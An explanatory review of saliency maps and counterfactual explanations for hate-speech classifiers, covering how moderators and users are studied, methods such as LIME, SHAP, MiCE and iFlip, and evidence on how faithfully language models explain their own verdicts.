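# Counterfactual and Saliency Explanations of Text Classifiers: What Readers Understand, How They Feel and How Well They Judge

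## Flagged posts, two kinds of explanation, and what is measured in readers

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to text, such as spam or not spam, hateful or not hateful. Social media platforms run classifiers over users' posts, and when a classifier flags a post as hateful, a content moderator often has to decide whether it stays up. The label alone gives the moderator little information, so computer scientists have devised ways to explain individual labels. One, a saliency map (also called feature attribution), highlights the words of the post that most influenced the classifier's output. Another, a counterfactual explanation, is a minimally changed version of the post that receives a different label. To find out which helps people more, researchers have measured whether readers come to understand the classifier, how much discomfort they feel, and how well they judge the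 posts.

The share of moderation decisions made by people is changing fast. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a study of tools that soften hateful text for moderators, cites the 2024 transparency report of the platform X, in which 99.75 per cent of the more than two million posts removed as hate speech had needed a human moderator. By contrast, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in March 2026 that more advanced AI systems would take over much of its review work, while people would keep the most complex decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts (Meta, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, language models had already replaced about half of the company's human moderation requests in 2025, and Meta planned to pass 90 per cent for some types of content. In Meta's tests, the models made 13 per cent fewer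 mistakes than human reviewers, but employees say that they miss nuance and take down posts that should stay, according to a *Guardian* report cited by Dupré (2026) in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. The moderators who remain will probably see fewer but harder posts, and more users will have posts removed without a human decision.

### One post, explained twice

An invented post about an invented nationality reads, "Marovians ruin every park they visit," and a classifier labels it hateful. A saliency map might give the post's words the following weights, where a larger number means that the word pushed the classifier more strongly towards that label.

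| Marovians | ruin | every | park | they | visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

A moderator would usually see the numbers as shades of colour, darkest on "Marovians" and paler on "ruin". The counterfactual for the same post might be "Tourists ruin every park they visit", which the classifier labels not hateful.

The saliency map shows the reader that the name of the nationality counted most and the verb second. It doesn't show what would happen if either word changed, such as whether the post would keep its label without "ruin". A list of separate weights is also a poor way to show that two words are insulting only in combination.

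The counterfactual shows that swapping the name, with everything else unchanged, flips the label. It does not show what any other edit would do, so a reader cannot tell from it whether "Marovians love every park they visit" would also escape the flag. Nor does a flip mean that the edited post is acceptable, because it only shows where the classifier draws its line, which may be in the wrong place. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, an experiment on anti-Asian hate speech, point to a tweet that was arguably still hateful after the edit, although the classifier now labelled it non-hateful.

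Both displays highlight words, but for different reasons, which can confuse a newcomer. A saliency map colours the words that influenced the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues' counterfactual screen coloured the words that differed between the original tweet and the edited one.

There is also the free-text explanation, a reason for the verdict written in ordinary sentences, which language models can now produce on demand.

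### Who reads the explanation

Moderators review flagged posts one after another. They need to make the right decision quickly and without avoidable harm to themselves. Park and colleagues review research that links regular exposure to such material with burnout, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. Highlighting is already the standard visual aid in moderation tools. In Park and colleagues' control condition, grey shading marked the group a comment was aimed at and underlining marked the offensive words. Human annotators supplied those marks, so they showed what people found offensive, whereas a saliency map shows which words influenced the classifier, and those may be different.

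People whose posts have been removed want to know which rule they broke and how to contest the decision. In the European Union they have a right to this information. The European Commission explains that, under the Digital Services Act, a hosting service that removes or restricts content must send the affected user a clear and specific statement of reasons. *Article 17* of the Act lists the required contents, including any use of automated means, the legal or contractual ground, an explanation of why the content breaches that ground, and the routes for redress. Neither a saliency map nor a counterfactual would meet these requirements alone. Highlighting "Marovians", for example, doesn't tell the user which rule the post broke. A counterfactual can still be of practical help, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest reading it as a proposed rewording that would make the tweet no longer hateful. The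 same rewording could also teach a determined user how to get the insult past the classifier.

Developers want to find faults in the classifier itself. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) lists the usual reasons for wanting an interpretable model, including identifying the influence of particular variables, knowing how the model will behave on given inputs and checking that it is unbiased. If most of the weight falls on "Marovians", a developer has reason to suspect that the classifier treats any mention of that nationality as hateful. An explanation that looks sensible but misdescribes the classifier is worse for developers than no explanation.

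### Understanding the classifier and judging the post

An explanation can improve a reader's understanding of the classifier without improving their decision about the post. Suppose a moderator works out from several saliency maps that the classifier reacts to the word "Marovians" regardless of the rest of the sentence. She can now predict that it will flag "Marovians opened a bakery on our street." But whether the post about parks breaks the platform's rules depends on the rules and the context. Knowing how the classifier reacts helps her decide this only indirectly, by making her warier of the flag.

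Conversely, a highlight on a slur in the middle of a long, rambling post may help a hurried moderator notice it and correctly remove the post, but she may still have no idea what the classifier will do with the next one.

Researchers distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what drove the classifier's output, from its plausibility, the degree to which it matches the reasons a person would give. If the classifier flagged the example almost entirely because of the word "Marovians", a map that darkens only that word is faithful. Many people, asked what is wrong with the post, would point to the accusation, "ruin every park", and would find a map that darkened those words more convincing. Readers can judge plausibility by looking at the explanation, but they cannot judge faithfulness from anything on the screen. Hase and Bansal cite a warning by the computer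 scientist Cynthia Rudin that explanations produced after the fact may be misleading approximations of the true computation. Anyone with access to the classifier can check a counterfactual directly by running the edited post through it to see whether the label flips, though this tests only that edit.

### Predicting the classifier's output

Researchers usually test understanding by measuring simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the classifier's output on new inputs. Hase and Bansal ran two versions of this test, using excerpts from film reviews and tables of personal data. In the forward test, participants study 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predict its output for new inputs. They then study the same examples with explanations and predict the outputs for the same new inputs again. The change in their score is the estimated effect of the explanations, though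 some of it might come from seeing the examples a second time. In the counterfactual test, participants see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output for an edited version of that input. Here "counterfactual" describes the edited input, so researchers can run the test with saliency maps or any other explanation.

A forward question about the invented classifier would be whether it flags "Marovians opened a bakery on our street". A counterfactual question would be whether it still flags the original post if "love" replaces "ruin".

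Hase and Bansal took two important precautions. They kept the explained examples apart from the forward test items, because some explanations include the predicted probability and so reveal the answer. They also balanced the items so that the model was right on half of them and wrong on the other half. Without this balance, a participant could do well while ignoring the model. If a classifier is right on 90 posts in 100, someone who judges every post correctly, and assumes the classifier does too, will predict 90 of its outputs. When the classifier is right on half the items, the same strategy predicts only 50 per cent of its outputs, which is no better than chance.

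### Discomfort and workload

Moderation studies measure discomfort with a questionnaire from psychology, the Scale of Positive and Negative Experience. Diener, Wirtz and colleagues tested it on 689 college students in *New Well-Being Measures* (2010). In its negative half, respondents rate six feelings (negative, bad, unpleasant, sad, afraid and angry) from 1 to 5, for a total between 6 and 30. Proxy moderators, who are participants recruited to stand in for professionals, fill it in before and after the task. The discomfort score is the second total minus the first, so someone who goes from 8 to 13 has a score of 5.

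In the original questionnaire, Diener and colleagues asked how often respondents had had each feeling over the past four weeks, a period they chose partly to avoid capturing a passing mood. Moderation experiments need to measure passing moods, so researchers have reworded the questions, though not all in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues asked about feelings "now", with answers from "Definitely not feeling so" through "Not sure" to "Definitely feeling so". Read literally, those answers measure how certain people are of a feeling more than how strong it is. Park and colleagues used "Not at all" to "Extremely", which is closer to measuring strength, and subtracted the negative total from the positive one. Their balance score runs from −24 to +24 and falls as people feel worse, whereas the negative score rises. A drop in cheerfulness lowers the balance score but does not change the negative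 score. Scores from the two studies are therefore not interchangeable.

The standard questionnaire for perceived workload is the NASA Task Load Index, which came out of aviation research. It covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In the original procedure, each person first compares the six in pairs and chooses which matters more to their sense of workload, and those choices are used to weight the ratings. Many researchers skip this step and add or average the ratings. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, looked at 29 studies that compared the short version with the original. The short version was more sensitive in some studies, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest. Hart, who developed the index, also notes that workload ratings don't necessarily change with performance, since people can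 do a hard task well but under unacceptable strain.

On the common form of the workload questionnaire, such as the Inclusive Interaction Lab's *RAW-NASA-TLX Questionnaire*, the performance rating runs from "Perfect" to "Failure", so a high number adds to the workload score. Nguyen and colleagues instead asked participants how successful they had been, from 1 for "Not at all" to 7 for "Completely". They describe the workload score as a sum of the six ratings and do not mention reversing this one. If two readers' other five ratings add up to 20, but one feels completely successful and the other not at all, a plain sum gives them 27 and 21, and the reader who felt successful appears to have had the heavier workload.

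### Accuracy, time and reliance

Accuracy is the share of a reader's decisions that match the labels in the dataset. People also produced those labels, and Park and colleagues treat accuracy as a baseline for comparing groups, not as an objective indicator of real-world performance. Time is how long the reader takes to do the task. It is hard to interpret alone because explanations take time to read and a slow reader may be either careful or confused.

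Reliance is how often a reader follows the classifier's verdict, right or wrong. Suppose the classifier flags ten posts as hateful, and six of them are. A moderator who deletes all ten follows the classifier every time and is right on six. A second moderator who deletes five of the hateful posts and one harmless one follows the classifier six times and is right on eight. The first moderator still has higher recall, the share of hateful posts that a reader catches, having caught all six while the second caught five. An explanation that makes the flag more persuasive would push readers towards deleting every flagged post, which would look like an improvement in a study that reported only recall.

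### Comparing groups of readers

In a between-subjects design, researchers randomly assign each participant to a single condition, such as saliency maps, counterfactuals or no explanation. Nguyen and colleagues chose this design so that seeing one kind of explanation would not affect responses to the other, and to reduce the effect of practice. The design also suits the measurement of discomfort, because nobody who has just read a batch of hateful posts can start a second round in a fresh mood. Its drawback is that the groups contain different people, whose ordinary differences make the effects of the explanations harder to detect, so researchers need many participants.

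Suppose 100 people work without explanations and their negative feelings rise by 3.0 points on average, while another 100 work with saliency maps and theirs rise by 1.5. In both groups the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals scatter around the average, is 5 points. Cohen's d expresses the gap in units of that scatter:

d = (3.0 − 1.5) / 5 = 0.3

By the usual convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.3 means that a randomly chosen person from the first group will have a larger rise than a randomly chosen person from the second about 58 times in 100. If the groups did not differ, it would be 50.

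The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large if explanations had no effect. For these groups it is about 0.035, which researchers would call statistically significant because it is below the customary threshold of 0.05. With 25 people in each group and the same averages and scatter, d would still be 0.3, but p would be about 0.29. Because p depends on sample size, a small study can easily miss a real effect, and even a trivial effect can be significant in a very large one.

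Even the larger study leaves the size of the effect uncertain. Its 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from a d of about 0.02 to one of about 0.58, or from almost no effect to a medium one. Making more comparisons also raises the chance that at least one will pass the 0.05 threshold by luck. A team that makes 20 independent comparisons where no real differences exist should expect one p-value below 0.05. Park and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction to address this, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons.

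## How saliency maps and counterfactuals are made for text

A classifier small enough to work out by hand shows where both kinds of explanation come from. This one has a fixed weight for every word: 1.6 for "idiots", 0.9 for "home" and 0.2 for "go". To score a post, it adds the weights of the words to a constant called the bias, here −1.0. The invented post "Idiots go home" therefore scores

−1.0 + 1.6 + 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.7

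The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), turns that score into a probability of 0.85 that the post is hateful. The classifier flags any post with a probability above 0.5.

This classifier's weights explain its predictions, so no special method is needed. Most classifiers in current research are neural networks such as BERT, whose base version has 110 million parameters, none of which is the weight of "idiots". To draw a saliency map for such a classifier, a program has to estimate how much each word mattered.

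### LIME

The best-known way to make a saliency map for text is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME uses only the classifier's outputs for the texts it submits, so it needs no access to the classifier's internals.

LIME starts by making many copies of the post. For each copy, it randomly picks how many words to keep, then which ones, and deletes the rest. It runs every copy through the classifier and records the probability. A three-word post has only eight possible copies, counting the intact post and the empty one.

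| Words left in the post | Probability of "hateful" |
|---|---|
| idiots go home | 0.85 |
| idiots home | 0.82 |
| idiots go | 0.69 |
| idiots | 0.65 |
| go home | 0.52 |
| home | 0.48 |
| go | 0.31 |
| (none) | 0.27 |

Copies close to the original count for more. LIME gives each copy z a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the post x, at a rate set by σ:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

It then fits a linear model, g, to the recorded probabilities. A linear model is just a constant plus one weight per word, like the toy classifier's score. LIME looks for the g that minimises

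Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the classifier's probability for a copy and g(z) is the linear model's estimate of it, so the sum is the total squared error, with nearby copies counting most. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite if g uses more than K words, so the reader sees at most K coloured words. Solving this exactly is impractical, so LIME first selects K words with Lasso, a standard statistical technique, and then fits their weights by least squares.

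If, for simplicity, all eight copies count equally, the fitted weights are 0.35 for "idiots", 0.19 for "home" and 0.04 for "go". Each weight is the average probability for the four copies that contain the word minus the average for the four that don't. LIME uses one colour for words that raise the label's probability and another for words that lower it.

The method can expose a bad classifier even when its accuracy is high. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that separated newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. The words the classifier relied on included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism class.

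LIME has weaknesses too. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the classifier's behaviour is far from linear even close to the post, there may be no linear model that describes it faithfully. LIME also samples randomly, so two runs on the same post can produce different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists the sampling among several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

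### Gradients and Shapley values

Gradient methods need access to the classifier's internals. They compute how fast the output changes when the numbers that represent a word change slightly. When the classifier is almost certain, this rate can be close to zero even for a decisive word. Integrated Gradients, a popular variant, therefore averages the rate along a path from a blank input to the actual post.

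Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. For text, a word's share is the average change in the output when the word joins some subset S of the other words:

φ(t) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S with t) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S that leaves out the word t, and n is the number of words. For "Idiots go home" the shares are again 0.35, 0.19 and 0.04. They add up to 0.58, the difference between the full post's probability and an empty post's. A post of 20 words has more than a million subsets, so SHAP, the standard tool, usually estimates the shares from a sample of them.

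The methods agree almost perfectly on the toy classifier but often disagree on a neural network. Word weights seem to track classifiers better than the main alternative, a list of if-then rules. In *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024) tested several tools of each type and found that word weights had higher fidelity.

### The smallest edit that flips the label

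A counterfactual explanation is the solution to a different problem. In the notation of Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation*, it is

x_cf = argmin c(x, z), subject to f(z) ≠ f(x)

The counterfactual is the text z with the lowest c among all texts that the classifier labels differently from the post x. Usually c is the distance between the two texts, sometimes with a penalty for unnatural wording.

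Deleting "idiots", the darkest word on the saliency map, from "Idiots go home" lowers the score to 0.1 and the probability to 0.52, so the post is still flagged. Replacing "idiots" with "people", which has a weight of −0.3, lowers the score to −0.2 and the probability to 0.45. This flips the label, which makes "People go home" a counterfactual.

The highlight thus shows which word contributed most to the verdict, while the edit shows a change that alters it. Removing "idiots", the word that contributed most, doesn't change the verdict on its own, and LIME could not have introduced "people" because it only deletes words.

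An edit can flip the label without changing the darkest word on the saliency map. Suppose the classifier gives "thanks" a weight of −2.0. Replacing "go", the palest word on the map, with "thanks" produces "Idiots thanks home", which scores −0.5, for a probability of 0.38.

That last edit is also gibberish, which is why researchers judge counterfactuals on three properties. Validity means the label flips, and researchers usually measure it by the flip rate, the share of edited texts that receive a new label. Minimality means the edit is small. One common measure divides the number of words inserted, deleted or substituted by the length of the original, which gives one third for "People go home". Fluency means the edited text reads naturally. Researchers often measure it by perplexity, a score from a language model that is low when each word is easy to predict from the ones before it.

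"Idiots thanks home" is valid and as small an edit as "People go home", but it isn't fluent. The three properties are hard to satisfy together because improving one tends to damage another. Smaller edits leave fewer ways to move the score across the threshold, so they fail more often. A search that optimizes only for flipping the label with few changes will find odd words that happen to have a strong effect on the classifier's score. A language model that rewrites the sentence freely will make it fluent, but may change so much that the reader can't tell which change mattered.

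### Ways of finding the edit

No program can check every possible text, so every practical method uses a shortcut. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are about 170 billion ways to replace two words in a 20-word post.

The easiest way to make a counterfactual is to allow only deletions. In the toy example no single deletion works, but removing "idiots" and "go" leaves "home", with a probability just under 0.5. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) applies the idea to language models that continue a prompt, and scores each prompt by how many of 100 continuations are toxic. For a prompt that began "A Florida teacher was suspended last month for forcing a", the model OLMo produced 24 toxic continuations. Hiding "forcing" reduced the number to 1, hiding "for" to 0, and hiding "a" to 4. Each counts as an explanation because it takes the score below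 the threshold of 5. The first makes sense to a person, but the other two probably show that the model behaves differently on broken sentences. A reader who saw only the explanation about "for" would learn very little.

A better option is to blank out part of the text and have a language model fill the gap. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021) first train an editor, based on the language model T5, to restore blanked words given the text's label, so that it learns which wording goes with which label. They then put the opposite label in front of the text to be explained and blank out the words with the largest gradients. The editor proposes 15 ways to fill the gaps. A binary search varies how much of the text to blank, up to 55 per cent. The program carries the three most promising versions into the next round and stops at the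 first one that flips the label.

On film reviews, MiCE flipped every label and changed 17 per cent of the words on average. When Ross and colleagues chose the words at random instead of by gradient, MiCE still flipped every label but changed 26 per cent of the words. Counterfactual methods often use a saliency method, as MiCE does, to choose where to edit. MiCE's drawbacks are that it needs extra training and access to the classifier's gradients, and takes about 15 seconds per review.

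Polyjuice, which Wu and colleagues released in 2021, writes altered sentences without using the classifier. It is a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on sentences paired with altered versions, each pair with a code for the type of change, such as negation, deletion or shuffling. A user supplies a sentence, optionally with a code and a blank to show where the change should go, and Polyjuice writes variations. A filter then picks those that change the classifier's prediction most. Because the classifier is used only at this last stage, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes Polyjuice as primarily a generator of datasets. *TIGTEC* (2023) objects that the training pairs don't exist for every classification task, and *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) reports that some of the generated sentences contain leftover placeholder words.

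The newest method is to ask a general-purpose language model for the edit. FIZLE, from 2024, does this in a single attempt. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) adds a loop, called iFlip, in which the language model proposes an edit and the classifier labels it. If the label hasn't flipped, the language model tries again with feedback, which may be the classifier's confidence, a list of the most influential words or a written critique. The loop ends as soon as an edit succeeds. When Wang and colleagues let the model keep editing after that, it sometimes undid the flip.

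### How good the edits are

McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, ran five methods on the same BERT classifiers, using 1,000 texts from each of two datasets. One dataset contains sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. In the other, the classifier decides whether a sentence answers a given question. HotFlip and CLOSS use the classifier's gradients to help replace individual words. HotFlip considers any word in the vocabulary, while CLOSS considers only words that a language model rates as plausible in that position. The other three methods were Polyjuice and two versions of FIZLE that use GPT-4 Turbo. The guided version of FIZLE first lists the important words and then edits some of them.

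| Method | Labels flipped: films | Labels flipped: questions | Similarity to original: films | Similarity to original: questions | Perplexity: films | Perplexity: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSS | 96% | 99% | 0.75 | 0.95 | 489 | 102 |
| FIZLE, simple | 88% | 42% | 0.70 | 0.77 | 277 | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85% | 26% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 312 | 80 |
| HotFlip | 63% | 88% | 0.86 | 0.92 | 653 | 132 |
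| Polyjuice | 35% | 39% | 0.53 | 0.69 | 139 | 80 |

CLOSS was the most reliable on both datasets, but its film sentences read much less naturally than those from the language models. Polyjuice's film sentences were the most natural by this measure, partly because it rewrote so much of them, but nearly two thirds of them failed to flip the label. GPT-4 Turbo did well on film reviews, where a swap such as "hated" for "loved" is usually enough to flip the label, but badly on the question task, where the decisive words are harder to guess without the classifier's gradients.

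A failed counterfactual is worse than a clumsy one because it gives the reader false information about the classifier. Anyone who shows counterfactuals to people therefore needs to check each one first or write them by hand, as Nguyen and colleagues did for their hate speech experiment.

The iFlip loop includes that check, and its flip rates are much higher. On news articles, with the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.3 writing the edits, FIZLE flipped 42 per cent of the labels, while iFlip with written critiques flipped 90 per cent. However, iFlip's edits were larger, with a similarity to the original of 0.53, compared with 0.71 for FIZLE. Across all their tests, Wang and colleagues report a 79 per cent relative gain in validity over the earlier methods, with a 5 per cent loss of similarity.

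Most of the gain seems to come from trying again and stopping at the first success, rather than from the feedback. With the smaller OLMo 2 model, FIZLE flipped 31 per cent of the news labels in one attempt. The loop reached 74 per cent with no feedback, 79 per cent when the feedback pointed to random words, and 80 per cent when it pointed to the words with the highest SHAP values. Written critiques did no better than no feedback on this dataset, although they helped on others.

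Wang and colleagues also asked people to rate the results on a six-point scale. Overall satisfaction averaged 5.1 for iFlip, 2.9 for FIZLE and 2.7 for CGG, another method based on prompting. Ratings of whether the counterfactual sufficiently explained the decision were similar, at 5.1, 3.3 and 2.8. The differences are large, but they come from three raters and ten news items. The raters judged only the quality of the counterfactuals, and nobody tested whether the raters could predict the classifier's next decision.

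### Language models that explain their own verdicts

In all of these comparisons, one program labels the text and another explains the label. A language model can do both, and a platform that already uses one for moderation might ask it what edit would have changed the label. The answer will usually sound convincing. Researchers check whether it is true by giving the edited text back to the model in a new conversation and seeing whether the label changes.

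In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) had seven open models edit texts to change the label, then classify the edited texts in a new conversation. On tweets about finance, between 65 and 88 per cent of the edits produced the intended label. On film reviews the range was 42 to 99 per cent, and the successful edits were drastic, with an edit distance of 42 to 80 per cent of the text's length. Keeping the earlier exchange in view raised one Mistral model's success rate on the tweets from 82 to 100 per cent, but lowered a small Llama model's from 65 to 35. A moderator who asks for an explanation and checks it in the same chat could therefore wrongly accept or wrongly reject it.

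With free text, nobody knows the smallest edit that would change a model's prediction, so it is hard to say how much more the model edited than it needed to. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by turning tabular data, such as a person's age and education, into sentences and having the model predict whether the person's income exceeded $50,000. There were only 1,920 combinations of attributes, so they could get the model's prediction for every one and find the smallest edit that changed it.

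When asked simply for a counterfactual, the models gave valid answers 97 per cent of the time on the income data, but the changes were much larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3, asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, gave the largest house in the dataset 46 per cent of the time. When the models were asked for the smallest possible change, validity on the income data dropped to 36 per cent because they now stopped short of the threshold. Across all models and datasets, only 15 per cent of the answers to this stricter request matched a true minimum. This is tabular data with two to four features per case, so the exact rates probably don't carry over to social media posts, but text methods face the same conflict between validity and minimality.

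Larger models are better at editing a text so that their own verdict on it flips. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from the LLaMA 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. On film reviews, the flip rate rose from 4 per cent for the smallest LLaMA to 89 per cent for the largest, and from 12 to 87 per cent for Qwen. Each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points. The edits mostly stayed close to the original, which looks more encouraging than the results from Mayne and colleagues. But film reviews are an easy case, because they are full of words like "dull" that a model can swap for their opposites. An edit that stays close to the original also isn't necessarily the smallest one that would flip the verdict. All ten models date from 2024, so current ones may well score higher.

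Kalyvas and colleagues also found that explanations can become more plausible without becoming more faithful. In one condition, the model first listed the words behind its verdict and then edited only those. Its edits usually overlapped more with the words that human annotators had marked as evidence, but they did not consistently flip more labels. For the largest Qwen model on film reviews, the share of edits that fell on human-marked evidence, a measure of plausibility, rose from 54 to 60 per cent, while the flip rate, a measure of faithfulness, fell from 94 to 83 per cent.

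### Highlights that fit some groups better than others

In hate speech classification, a saliency map's plausibility, or how well it matches human reasons, depends on whom the post is about. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert, 2026) used HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts in which annotators marked the words that justified their label. The study scored each map by how highly it ranked the marked words. A score of 1 means that every marked word ranked above every unmarked one.

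For a BERT classifier with Integrated Gradients, posts about women had the highest average score, 0.58, and posts about refugees the lowest, 0.47. The gap is 0.11, although the authors give it as 0.08 in their summary. With SHAP on the same classifier, the scores were lower and the order changed, with posts about Arabs highest at 0.45 and posts about Jewish people lowest at 0.37. Which group gets the worst explanations therefore depends partly on the tool. Chance may also play a part, since the dataset has relatively few posts about refugees.

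Talukdar and colleagues narrowed the gap by training the classifier to predict the annotators' marks as well as the label, and by penalising it for storing information about which group a post concerned. With Integrated Gradients, every group then scored between 0.60 and 0.63. This makes the maps more plausible but does not show that they are more faithful. With the ordinary classifier, a moderator reading a post about refugees is less likely to see colour on the words a person would point to. The scores don't show whether the classifier used the wrong words or the saliency method misidentified the words it used.

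## Three views on which explanation serves readers better

A platform would have to choose which explanation to show even if every saliency map were faithful and every counterfactual flipped the label. Some researchers favour counterfactuals because they resemble the explanations people give one another. Saliency maps are quick to read and add no text to the screen. Other researchers think neither is enough, because both only identify words and a moderator needs to know what is wrong with the post.

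### The case for counterfactuals

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. One of its main conclusions is that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one event happened rather than another. Philosophers call the event that happened the fact and the alternative the foil.

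People often leave the foil unspoken, but whether an answer is good depends on it. In Miller's example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" explains why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either action. A good answer cites something that makes the difference between the fact and the foil.

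Contrastive answers can also be shorter. A full explanation of why a program labelled a picture as a beetle would have to mention the animal's legs, eyes, wings and so on, but its six legs are enough to explain why the program chose "beetle" rather than "spider". The foil is also usually similar to the fact. According to *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), people are more likely to ask why a bird is a crow rather than a magpie than to ask why it is a crow rather than an emu.

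Ross and colleagues had this theory in mind when they designed MiCE. They object that highlights don't specify the foil. One example is a question about where to find a clean pillow case that is not in use, to which the answer is "the drawer". The words "not in use" explain why the answer isn't "on the bed", while "clean" explains why it isn't "in the laundry hamper". One set of highlights can't give both explanations, but two edits can. Deleting "not" changes the answer to the bed, and replacing "clean" with "dirty" changes it to the hamper.

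A hate speech classifier has only two labels, so the foil is always "not hateful". This weakens the argument for contrastive explanation, which was supposed to avoid long answers. Miller cites the philosopher Peter Lipton, who showed that explaining why something is so, rather than not so, means listing all its causes. But a counterfactual also gives readers a second post for comparison. They can then ask why the classifier flags "Marovians ruin every park they visit" and not "Tourists ruin every park they visit", and the answer is the one word that differs.

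However, the moderator may have had a different comparison in mind. If she was wondering whether the accusation mattered, an edit to "ruin" would have helped her more. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), which applies the contrastive theory to language models, warns that choosing the foil is not trivial even when people explain things to each other. Byrne (2019), in *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, similarly concludes from research on human reasoning that counterfactuals can make a system's decisions intelligible, but that some help much more than others.

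Not all philosophers accept the theory. Some of those Miller cites think people also ask plain questions with no foil, usually out of curiosity, and ask contrastive ones when something surprises them. If so, a counterfactual should be most useful to a moderator who disagrees with the flag. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports a more basic doubt from the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who thinks traditional theories of explanation can already handle contrastive questions.

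### Finding the decision boundary

The second argument for counterfactuals, which does not depend on psychology, is that they show the reader an input on the other side of the classifier's decision boundary. This boundary separates the inputs that get one label from the inputs that get the other. A list of word weights does not include such an input.

Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, made this case for programs that keep advertisements off objectionable web pages, including pages with hate speech. Word scores, they argue, show which words have the most influence but not which combination of words produced the label. They therefore define an explanation as a set of words E in a document D such that

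C(D without E) ≠ C(D), and C(D without E′) = C(D) for every smaller set E′ within E

where C is the classifier. In other words, deleting the whole set changes the label, but deleting only part of it does not.

The toy classifier's verdict on "Idiots go home" has two such explanations, "idiots" with "go" and "idiots" with "home". The reader learns that either "go" or "home" must be removed along with the insult, even though "home" has nearly five times the weight of "go" on the saliency map.

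Explanations of this kind can also teach people about the material. For one page labelled as adult content, Martens and Provost's program returned a set of six words, including "welcome". Many adult sites open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age, which explains a word that might otherwise look like a mistake.

The method suits flagged posts better than missed ones. Martens and Provost note that when a page is not flagged, the explanation is often just that it contained none of the many word combinations that would have triggered the flag. This is a problem for a developer who wants to know why the classifier missed an insult, but it matters little to a moderator whose queue contains only flagged posts.

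### Telling people what to change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, focus on people affected by automated decisions. Their standard example is an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have received it on £45,000. They want explanations to help such people understand the decision, contest it if it is wrong, and learn what to change to get a better result next time. This last aim is often called recourse.

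They argue that none of these aims requires explaining how the model works inside. A modern neural network has millions of parameters, while people can hold about seven items in working memory, so a full account might be useless to the applicant even if someone could write it. A counterfactual describes only how the result depends on facts about the applicant. It also reveals less about the model, so a company can more easily protect its trade secrets.

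Wachter and colleagues think that methods like LIME serve recourse badly, because a simple model fitted around one case may mislead anyone who moves away from it. They compare this to directing a driver north by pointing, which works for a short trip, but on a longer one the road may double back. In their numerical example, a straight line fitted at one point of a curve predicts a score of −10 at x = −2.5, where the true score is 91.5. A counterfactual search finds that x = 2.15 reaches the target. They concede that the two methods serve different purposes, and that a counterfactual doesn't help someone who wants to know the slope of the curve at their own position.

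Recourse is in one respect easier for someone whose post was removed than for a borrower, because a writer can change any word at once, whereas few people can raise their income by £15,000. But a higher income normally makes a borrower better able to repay, while a suggested rewording may only hide the insult from the classifier. A person who wanted to complain about Marovians also gains little from learning that a complaint about tourists would have stayed up.

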